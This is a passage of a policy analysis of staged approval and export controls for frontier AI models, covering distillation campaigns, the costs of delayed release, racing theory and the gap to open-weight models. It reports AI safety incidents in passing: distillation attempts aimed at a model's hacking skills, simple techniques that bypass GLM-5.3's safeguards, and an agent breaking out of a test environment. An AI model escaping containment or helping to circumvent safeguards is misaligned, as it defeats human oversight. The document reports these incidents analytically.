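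The US government supports the allegations and goes further. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six firms of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) and called distillation the "critical core" of their development. The agencies presumably have intelligence that outsiders lack, but the advisory is careless in places. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025.

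It is much harder to show how much distillation has helped the companies that do it. Anthropic says its experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes an effect likely, but it doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. SCSP points out that a shrinking benchmark gap can't be used to tell the effect of distillation from Chinese engineers' own progress. On its reading of one broad index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by that November. Most of the narrowing came before the documented campaigns, so distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

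CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argues that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower". That seems fair, since a copy can't be made before the original is available but may follow soon after. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If officials hold a model at the partner stage for two months, they probably delay the start of copying by about two months.

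Filters can also protect a specific ability after general release. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection. A developer with strict safeguards can therefore prevent most copying of a dangerous ability from its own model while a competitor's model leaks it. The NSA and its partners say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable to train Kimi K3, so the filters apparently did not protect all of Fable's other abilities. Uren had predicted in July that the grey market would soon be selling access to Fable.

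### Whether an online service has a chokepoint

R Street argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can record a machine's serial number, assess the building that houses it and return a year later to check that it is still there. A hosted model has no storage site to visit, and users sign up for access with an email address and a form. R Street adds that the June order would not have stopped an American from asking Fable a question and sending the answer to a friend abroad.

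A hosted model does have a chokepoint, and in some ways a better one than physical exports have. Every request has to reach a computer running the weights, and whoever operates that computer can record the request, slow it down or refuse it. Anthropic, for example, cut off two models worldwide within five hours. Customs officers cannot switch off a machine tool that has already reached a foreign factory. Tech Policy Press argues that control over use turns companies into gatekeepers for the government.

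A provider can close any account, but it knows little about the people behind its accounts. It can enforce a total shutdown almost perfectly, and limit access to a short list of approved users nearly as well, but any more selective restriction depends on identity checks, which are sometimes wrong. Uren similarly thinks the June controls would probably have stopped distillation, but only because they blocked everyone. Cloud companies also sell access to the same models, so firms cannot recognise a campaign spread across their platforms unless they share what they see.

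The federal agencies recommend that providers subtly worsen their answers to customers they suspect of distillation, a less drastic step than cutting them off. This avoids alerting the culprit, but a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects also gets worse answers without being told, and so has no reason to appeal.

Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, so a developer relies mainly on its own terms of service, bans and lawsuits. Banning a copier's accounts stops it from distilling the developer's next model, provided that it cannot buy new accounts, but leaves the existing copy intact. If the copier publishes the copy's weights, anyone can download them. Anthropic warns that the original's safeguards do not carry over to the copy, and that a copy can gain dangerous abilities even from exchanges that contain little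 about dangerous subjects.

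## What waiting costs a developer and when it pays to comply

A developer that holds a model back from foreign customers loses sales during the wait, and some of those customers never come back. The cost of the wait is

C = d × f × m × R + s × V

The first half of the formula is the profit the developer misses while it waits. It multiplies the days of delay (d), the foreign share of sales (f), the revenue the new model would add per day (R) and the margin (m), which is the part of each extra dollar left after the cost of serving the customer. The second half is the profit lost from foreign customers who leave for good. It multiplies the share who leave (s) by the profit the developer would have earned from all its foreign customers for as long as they stayed (V).

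A developer that cares only about money complies as long as C is less than the cost of refusing. That cost is the penalty multiplied by the chance that officials impose it, plus the value of the officials' goodwill. Goodwill seems to have mattered to OpenAI in June. According to RANE, a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI called accepting the limits on GPT-5.6 the best way to work with the administration towards wider access later.

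### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the wait lasts 30 days, 40 per cent of sales are foreign, the margin is one half and the new model would add $20 million a day in sales. The missed profit is 30 × 0.4 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $120 million. Suppose also that the foreign customer base is worth $10 billion. How many customers leave depends on whether they can get an equally new model elsewhere.

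| | The developer waits alone | All its rivals wait too |
|---|---|---|
| Profit missed during the wait | $120 million | $120 million |
| Foreign customers lost for good | 2% | 0.2% |
| Lifetime margin lost with them | $200 million | $20 million |
| Total cost | $320 million | $140 million |

If refusing would cost the developer $200 million, it will comply with a rule that binds everyone and defy one that binds only itself.

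A penalty of that size is plausible. When Anthropic switched off its models for 18 days in June, Americans lost access as well, so f was 1. With the other numbers unchanged, such a shutdown would cost 18 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $180 million, before counting any customers who leave. But a developer that saw only a 50% chance that officials would repeat it would expect to lose $90 million. Goodwill would then have to be worth at least $50 million for even the common wait to be worthwhile.

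A wait that applies to Americans too costs more per day. Over 30 days the missed profit would be $300 million, and the same $200 million penalty would no longer outweigh it. But the cost depends on how long the review delays the launch, and a developer can shorten that delay by submitting the model before finishing its own tests. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 for about a month before launch, but the public waited only 13 days after the first customers got it. Using the illustrative numbers, those 13 days would cost $130 million, less whatever the first customers spent.

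### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's IPO filings provide real figures for some of the example's invented numbers. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the Chinese financial news report *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (东方财富网, 2026). That is a little less than the example assumes, and the share may have changed since, because the company is now several times larger.

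Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day. A new model that adds $20 million a day would therefore raise sales by about 11 per cent. That increase looks reasonable, since average daily revenue rose by $57 million between the second and third quarters, though new models were surely not the only reason.

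The margin is harder to estimate. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A delay would still cost Anthropic money despite that loss, which includes research, training and other costs that continue during a wait. If the company has already paid for the computers, losing a sale saves it very little, so the margin on lost sales could be well above one half. It could recover some of the lost income by using the idle computers to train its next model.

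The example values the foreign customer base at $10 billion, which is much too low for Anthropic. If foreign customers provide a third of its revenue, a 50% margin on that share gives about $11 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. If they stay for three years, they are worth about $34 billion. With those figures, a 30-day wait costs about $780 million if Anthropic waits alone and $170 million if its competitors wait too. Nearly all the cost of waiting alone then comes from customers who leave, so the estimate depends mostly on s, which nobody has published.

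Anthropic's customers can probably leave quite easily. The same Chinese report puts subscriptions at less than 20 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue and sales through partners such as Amazon and Google at about 47 per cent. Amazon also sells OpenAI's models, so a customer who buys through Amazon can switch without finding a new supplier.

The June shutdown is the nearest thing to a test of whether customers leave. Sacra's figures show Anthropic's revenue growth falling from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Lost customers could be part of the reason, but a company of that size was unlikely to keep more than doubling its revenue every three months. Quarterly revenue also rose by $5.4 billion just after the shutdown, which makes a mass departure unlikely. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar actions could do "significant reputational harm",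 according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report. It also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but in connection with February's dispute with the Pentagon.

### How much of a lead 30 days uses up

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, so a 30-day wait is about as long as the gap between the launches. A developer with a market lead that short can lose all of it if it waits and its rival doesn't.

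A 30-day wait looks smaller when measured by technical progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic calculates its own version. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year on it, or 1.3 points in 30 days. Between 5 February and 7 April 2026, however, the company's best score rose by roughly 8 points, or about 4 points in 30 days.

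Small differences of this kind are hard to detect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of almost 7 points. The two versions of the index are not directly comparable, but a customer who waited 30 days at the older pace would probably not notice the difference in general ability. Someone waiting for a particular ability, such as finding software flaws, might notice a difference at once.

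A developer can also work on its next model while a release is delayed, so it can stay ahead technically even if it loses its market lead. Soon after the wait ends, it may have a better model to offer, which should bring some customers back and keep s low.

### Two companies and one rule

Suppose two American developers, A and B, face the same rule and must each decide whether to wait. With the illustrative numbers and a $200 million penalty for releasing early, their costs in millions of dollars are as follows.

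| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 140, B 140 | A 320, B 200 |
| A releases early | A 200, B 320 | A 200, B 200 |

A should wait if it expects B to wait, because 140 is less than 200, and release early if it expects B to release early. This is an assurance game, in which both companies prefer that both wait, but neither wants to wait alone. With these numbers, A should wait only if it thinks the chance that B will wait is greater than two in three.

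Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a worse situation, a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by breaking the rule even when it is sure the other will keep it. Whether that is true here depends on where the departing customers go. The table includes no gain to B from them. But A loses $180 million more in customers when it waits alone than when both wait, and B may win some of that business. If B wins more than $60 million of it, B does better to release early whatever A does, and the same is true for A with the roles reversed.

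If B would win the whole $180 million by releasing early, keeping it waiting would take a penalty above $320 million, the same as for a company waiting alone. A common rule needs a smaller penalty only if breaking it doesn't win many of the rival's customers. Officials could reduce the gain from breaking the rule by making a developer that releases early wait longer for approval of its next model, but only if the developer expects to need their approval again.

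### A foreign rival outside the rule

A foreign developer that doesn't need American approval pays no penalty and can sell throughout the wait. If American developers all wait, waiting costs each of them $120 million, plus $100 million for every 1 per cent of its foreign customers that it loses for good. If the penalty is $200 million, complying with the common rule costs more than breaking it once foreign rivals permanently take more than 0.8 per cent of those customers during a single wait. How easily they can do this depends on how closely Chinese models match American ones and whether customers trust the Chinese models.

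A developer may also incur this loss with every release. If it releases four models a year and loses 0.8 per cent of its foreign customers during each wait, it loses about 3 per cent in a year. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes a passage in Anthropic's prospectus warning investors that tighter Western regulation could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Prospectuses routinely list even unlikely risks, so the passage shows only that Anthropic considers such a loss possible.

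A higher penalty can keep American developers waiting for approval despite a foreign rival, but it won't stop customers from switching to that rival. American developers then comply with the rule but lose foreign market share.

### What theory predicts about racing

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build a powerful system first. Each has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. More care slows a team down. The fastest team wins, and the probability that its system causes no disaster equals its level of care. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory no better than a disaster.

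When every team knows the others' skill, the leader's level of care equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead has a care level of 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.2 when enmity is 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own care to overtake. The leader is therefore more careful when its lead is larger and less careful when enmity is higher. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams can become less careful as they learn more about one another's skill, because those in a close race discover that it is close.

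Their model fits staged approval only in part. It has a single race with one winner, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic release models every few months and both keep most of their customers. A developer therefore has much less to fear from losing one round by 30 days than it would if there were only one round. The companies might still behave as in the model if they came to believe that the first to automate AI research would stay ahead permanently.

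Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, are more hopeful. They accept that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, but argue that companies and governments can change this. They say companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other to do so, when both gain from cooperating, and when both suffer if neither cooperates. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone and its rival gains little by taking advantage of it.

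The two-company example has a number for most of these. Trust is the two-in-three chance that A needs. The loss from cooperating alone is the $120 million by which the cost of waiting exceeds the penalty, and the rival's gain is the business that B wins. Officials can change the loss and the gain directly, for instance by shortening the wait or starting it for both companies on the same day. They have less influence over trust, especially if the rule and the companies' compliance with it are secret.

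### What companies promise and what they do

Some developers' safety policies let them relax their requirements if rivals don't keep up. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

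Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote. Under it, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. A revision in February 2026 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

These clauses are about safeguards and don't mention waiting for a government, but they follow the same reasoning as company A, which waits if B does. This reasoning can help a common rule hold, because a developer that breaks the rule knows its rivals may stop holding back too. It can also give a company an excuse to stop holding back, since the company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

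OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless each accepted some delay unilaterally. In September, after an agent broke out of a closed test environment, OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time, which it said came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the main reason was to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

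Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. That is four to six times as long, and it is the best available measure of how much longer a developer will wait if its competitors must wait too. The comparison is imperfect because it concerns use inside the company, not sales, and because Amodei gives up nothing by proposing a law that Congress may never pass.

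Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a stock that had fallen below its offer price the week before, but it does count against the idea that investors automatically punish restraint.

The formula also assumes that developers care only about money, which may be too cynical about Anthropic. The company is a public benefit corporation, and the cover pages of its *Form S-1* (2026) state that it must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, though he is not a neutral judge of that. Still, a company with a duty to balance these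 interests can defend a costly wait to its shareholders more easily than an ordinary company can.

### The proposals for common limits

By the summer of 2026, many people at AI companies wanted someone to impose a common rule. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that staff, including senior executives, had asked the US government in a statement to help build the tools for slowing AI development. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race by themselves.

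On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

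This form of staged approval would restrict what developers build as well as whom they sell to. Customers would also have much less reason to leave, since no participating company could offer them a much stronger model. But Altman and Brockman did not propose an initial limit, or say who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Without a penalty, developers would have only goodwill and concern for their reputations as reasons to comply.

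They chose perplexity as the yardstick, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own scores a few days earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", though he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. Armstrong and his co-authors' result is a reason to be careful, because two companies that learn they are evenly matched may both speed up. But companies can't verify a common limit without exchanging this sort of information, so some of that risk is probably unavoidable.

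Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but objected to relying on perplexity because it reflects only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback.

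凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but Anthropic's capability index puts them at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 scored higher than o3 on pretraining but lower on overall ability (137 against 149), so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

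Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily make its score look worse without weakening the model. He expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. He would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

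*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming the score. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones unless they could read a company's training code and data.

They also warn that developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit did not let them use. A company that broke the agreement could then catch up very quickly with where it would have been without the limit. The gain from breaking the agreement therefore grows the longer the agreement lasts, so a penalty that is large enough in the first month may be too small after a year. Larsen and his co-authors still think the limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance.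 That seems right, and Kaplan's objections are mostly reasons to measure more things. The lack of a judge and a penalty is a bigger problem, because better measurement doesn't give anyone a reason to stay within the limit.

### When approval is worth having

Approval can also win customers. A hospital may buy a medical device sooner because a regulator has tested it, and a bank might do the same with an AI model. In the worked example, a developer would recover the $140 million cost of a common wait if approval increased the value of its foreign customer base by 1.4 per cent. In a related argument about a "Race to the Top", Amodei writes that job candidates often choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and competitors then become interested in copying it. Customers sometimes have a similar effect, he writes.

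The American review isn't yet much use as a certificate. The government publishes neither its standard nor its results, so a buyer in Frankfurt can't tell what a model has passed. The review also concentrates on dangerous abilities, while a bank mostly wants to know whether the model is reliable. Some foreign buyers may even be put off because American intelligence agencies examined the model first. Published results from a testing body that other governments recognised would be worth more to a developer, and would give it a reason other than threats to stay in the scheme.

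Large companies may welcome an approval requirement for the less admirable reason that it keeps out newcomers. Suppose a review costs $5 million in staff time and secure storage, whatever the company's size. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about 40 minutes, but a start-up with $20 million in annual sales would have to spend a quarter of that.

There is some evidence against this suspicion. OpenAI publicly objected to officials approving its customers, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI could afford any review, reportedly opposed the stricter draft of the executive order. A start-up would also probably escape review until its systems reached the frontier, so the burden would fall on it just as it began to threaten the leaders. If the leading companies came to value that protection, they would have a reason to defend the review even if it no longer made anyone safer.

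## Foreign alternatives and the response of other governments

A foreign customer who can't get a new American model uses the next best one, and so loses only the difference in performance between the two. If the new model catches 95 of every 100 mistakes in a contract and the next best catches 93, a law firm in Madrid misses two more mistakes per hundred until it can use the new model.

The best substitute for a restricted American model is often another American model. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers abroad could still buy its older models and everything OpenAI and Google had on sale. A Chinese or European model becomes the best remaining choice only if all the American developers hold back their new models for long enough.

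The difference also matters more for some tasks than others. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent closed model, but costs fall sharply once an open model can do the task. A firm that uses AI to sort customer emails may lose nothing under a restriction, while one that uses it to find flaws in its own software could lose a lot.

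### The general gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

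These figures give a rough idea of how long foreign customers would tolerate waiting. If every new American model reached them 30 days late, the American models available to them would still be about two months ahead of Kimi. With a 90-day wait, that lead would be almost gone, and they could download a model about as good for free. The lead is shorter just after a Chinese release. It was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

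Price may also lead customers to switch before the gap closes. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index at its October launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and cost half as much as Opus. If officials had kept Fable 5.2 from foreign customers in November, those customers would have had to decide whether Opus's three-point lead was worth twice the price. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Kimi, so customers who wanted a cheaper model did not need a Chinese one.

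Other estimates of the gap are slightly larger. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months and 8 points on its capabilities index in the first part of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also reports a four-month gap, citing a Mozilla study. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot train for. The three-month estimate for Kimi may therefore be too low. Raschka's method also leaves out closed models that developers have built but not released, so the government and trusted partners may be further ahead than public figures suggest.

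A customer who insists on a European model probably has to accept a wider gap, since Kimi leads all other open-weight models on Raschka's measure. The main European candidate is Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in late October, according to The Next Web. Alibaba claims that Qwen4-Max, which it launched in mid-November, rivals the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, Bloomberg reported. But Qwen4-Max is not open-weight, so a foreign customer who uses it over the internet could lose access as suddenly as Anthropic's customers did in June.

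### The gap in cyber ability

Officials restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, and the gap in general capability is a poor measure of that. In June the most capable open-weight model for cyber work was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI judged its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, agreed on short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 closer to a model from November 2025. A foreign user without access to Mythos 5 could therefore get the hacking ability of a model four to seven months old.

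Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the difference considerably. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. By late September, Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but did not work against Claude models with safeguards.

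Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in such a finding, but government testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees concluded from GLM-5.3 that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The two claims probably rest on different measures, since a model can match Mythos Preview at building attacks and still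 trail on an index that combines many cyber tests.

| Ability | Open-weight model | Distance behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days, or 31 points | Raschka |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Limiting access to Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders roughly five months before anyone could download a similar model. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders in Project Glasswing used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That is a real benefit, but systems stay exposed until the flaws are fixed and users such as hospitals install the patches. The five-month gap also means that an export control on Mythos-class models imposed in April would have lost much of its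 effect by the autumn.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai staged its own release, holding back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. So Chinese developers do sometimes wait, but two weeks gives defenders far less time than five months.

Some attackers don't need a frontier model. The House chairs cite public reports that the attackers who breached several large South Korean banks in late September and early October used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. Restricting the strongest American model would not have stopped such an attack.

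### Whether restriction makes customers switch

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many foreign customers stopped using American models because of the June order. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, which rules out a mass departure but not a smaller one. Use of open-weight models is hard to measure because customers often pay the developer nothing.

Comparing how many foreign and American customers left in June doesn't show the effect of restricting foreign access, because Anthropic cut off both groups. Z.ai also published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, four days after the order, and a good free model would have attracted users even without the order. Project Glasswing offers a cleaner comparison, because its American members had Mythos 5 back in July while its foreign members were still waiting. But there were few foreign members, and no open-weight model then matched Mythos 5.

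There is much better evidence that customers switch for other reasons. When the House chairs opened their investigation in April, six weeks before the order, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) already described adoption of Chinese models as growing. The three companies they looked at were American, so none was a foreign customer waiting for permission to use an American model.

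IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

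The chairs attribute this to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. Technology executives Brian Armstrong of the crypto company Coinbase and Flo Crivello of the start-up Lindy have publicly recommended Chinese models as a way to save money, according to a CNBC report reposted on Slashdot.

If American firms with full access to American models choose Chinese ones, much of the same switching abroad would have happened without any restriction. But restrictions give a company in Seoul that was already tempted by the price of Chinese models one more reason to switch, because it learns that Washington can cut off its access overnight. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for later versions, which matters to a buyer who has just been through the events of June.

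How long a customer stays away depends on how deeply it has built the replacement into its systems. DoorDash said it could move most of its uses off Chinese models almost immediately, but estimated six months for one model embedded in a larger system. A customer that can switch easily can leave during a 30-day wait and come back afterwards, but one that has spent half a year rebuilding around Kimi probably won't return for a slightly better model. Long or repeated waits are therefore likely to do disproportionate damage.

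*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and funding an American open-weight effort to compete with them. Funding that effort conflicts with staged approval, because foreigners could also download a strong American open-weight model, and the US review does not cover open-weight models. If Amazon's Ergo and its successors improve, restrictions on closed models will withhold less capability from anyone.

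### How other governments responded

Canada's government gained access to Mythos in early June, days before Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 for everyone. Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, reported that Canadians took the order as a sign that middle powers need guaranteed access to foreign frontier models, and as a warning about relying on American technology. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called it a "massive wake-up call". Gomez has a commercial interest in that view, but both concerns are reasonable. The first is a reason to negotiate for access, and the second is a reason to pay for an alternative.

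Negotiations have given allies little they can depend on. The European Union was offered access to Mythos but lost it within days. Since October, developers have been allowed, but not required, to show Britain new models before release. None of these arrangements obliges anyone to maintain a European or Canadian agency's access during the next scare.

Chinese models are easier to test. The British and Japanese institutes evaluated Z.ai's open-weight models without needing anyone's consent. They can test an unreleased American model only if its developer lets them, and in June the developer's permission was not enough because the US government could overrule it.

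Many governments were already paying for domestic AI before the order:

- India's cabinet approved about $1.25 billion for its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024.
- Japan's economy ministry began subsidising computing power for Japanese models the same year.
- Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million in December 2024.
- The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres in February 2025.
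- Britain set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit in June 2025.
- In the Gulf, a state institute in Abu Dhabi has published open-weight models since 2023, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched the AI company Humain in May 2025.

Most of these sums are small compared with what frontier developers spend. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in a single quarter of 2026, four times India's budget for the whole mission. The European fund is large enough to matter, but it pays for computing centres, which will mostly need American chips. Most countries' realistic way to protect themselves against an American cutoff is therefore to adapt somebody else's open-weight model, as Airbnb did, and the best of these models are currently Chinese.

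### China's draft controls

That insurance depends on China continuing to allow exports of its models. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their list of prohibited and restricted exports, in Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November.

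The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, which would need a licence, according to the ministry's question-and-answer document (MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). AI that generates and mutates malicious code is on the prohibited list, and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities is on the restricted list. The ministry says attackers could use the technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, which is the same kind of reason American officials gave for restricting Mythos.

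How a foreign customer fares depends on how it gets the model. Take a bank in Jakarta that wants a restricted Chinese model:

| How the bank gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, an app, a website or online software | Not covered |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Not covered |
| From the developer's own cloud outside China | Automatic licence possible |
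| Installed on the bank's own servers | Covered as a technology export |

A developer that wants to publish new weights also qualifies for an automatic licence, which the ministry says is essentially immediate after filing. The draft is therefore nearly the opposite of the June order, in which Commerce restricted hosted access to two models. China would control some transfers of the technology itself but would not restrict hosted access, while the American review does not cover open weights.

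The ministry says that most of the listed technologies come with specific technical thresholds. If models with more than 2 trillion parameters were restricted, for example, the rule would cover a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). It would not cover GLM-5.3, which has only 320 billion parameters but is better at hacking. A threshold based on size would therefore do more to protect China's commercial lead than to improve computer security.

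Until the revised list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register with the ministry before they transfer a technology's ownership abroad, license it for use abroad, or give a foreigner control of its owner. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The ministry can require registration in other cases by notice. Moonshot still published Kimi's weights 19 days after the announcement. But the ministry can see from registrations who is buying what, and it could later make the automatic licence harder to get. The House chairs cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

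### Two exporters restricting at once

If China held back its best models, American controls would be easier to sustain. Customers who had to wait for a new American model would have fewer good alternatives, so American developers would lose fewer of them and have less reason to lobby against the wait. This could happen without a treaty or talks between the two governments.

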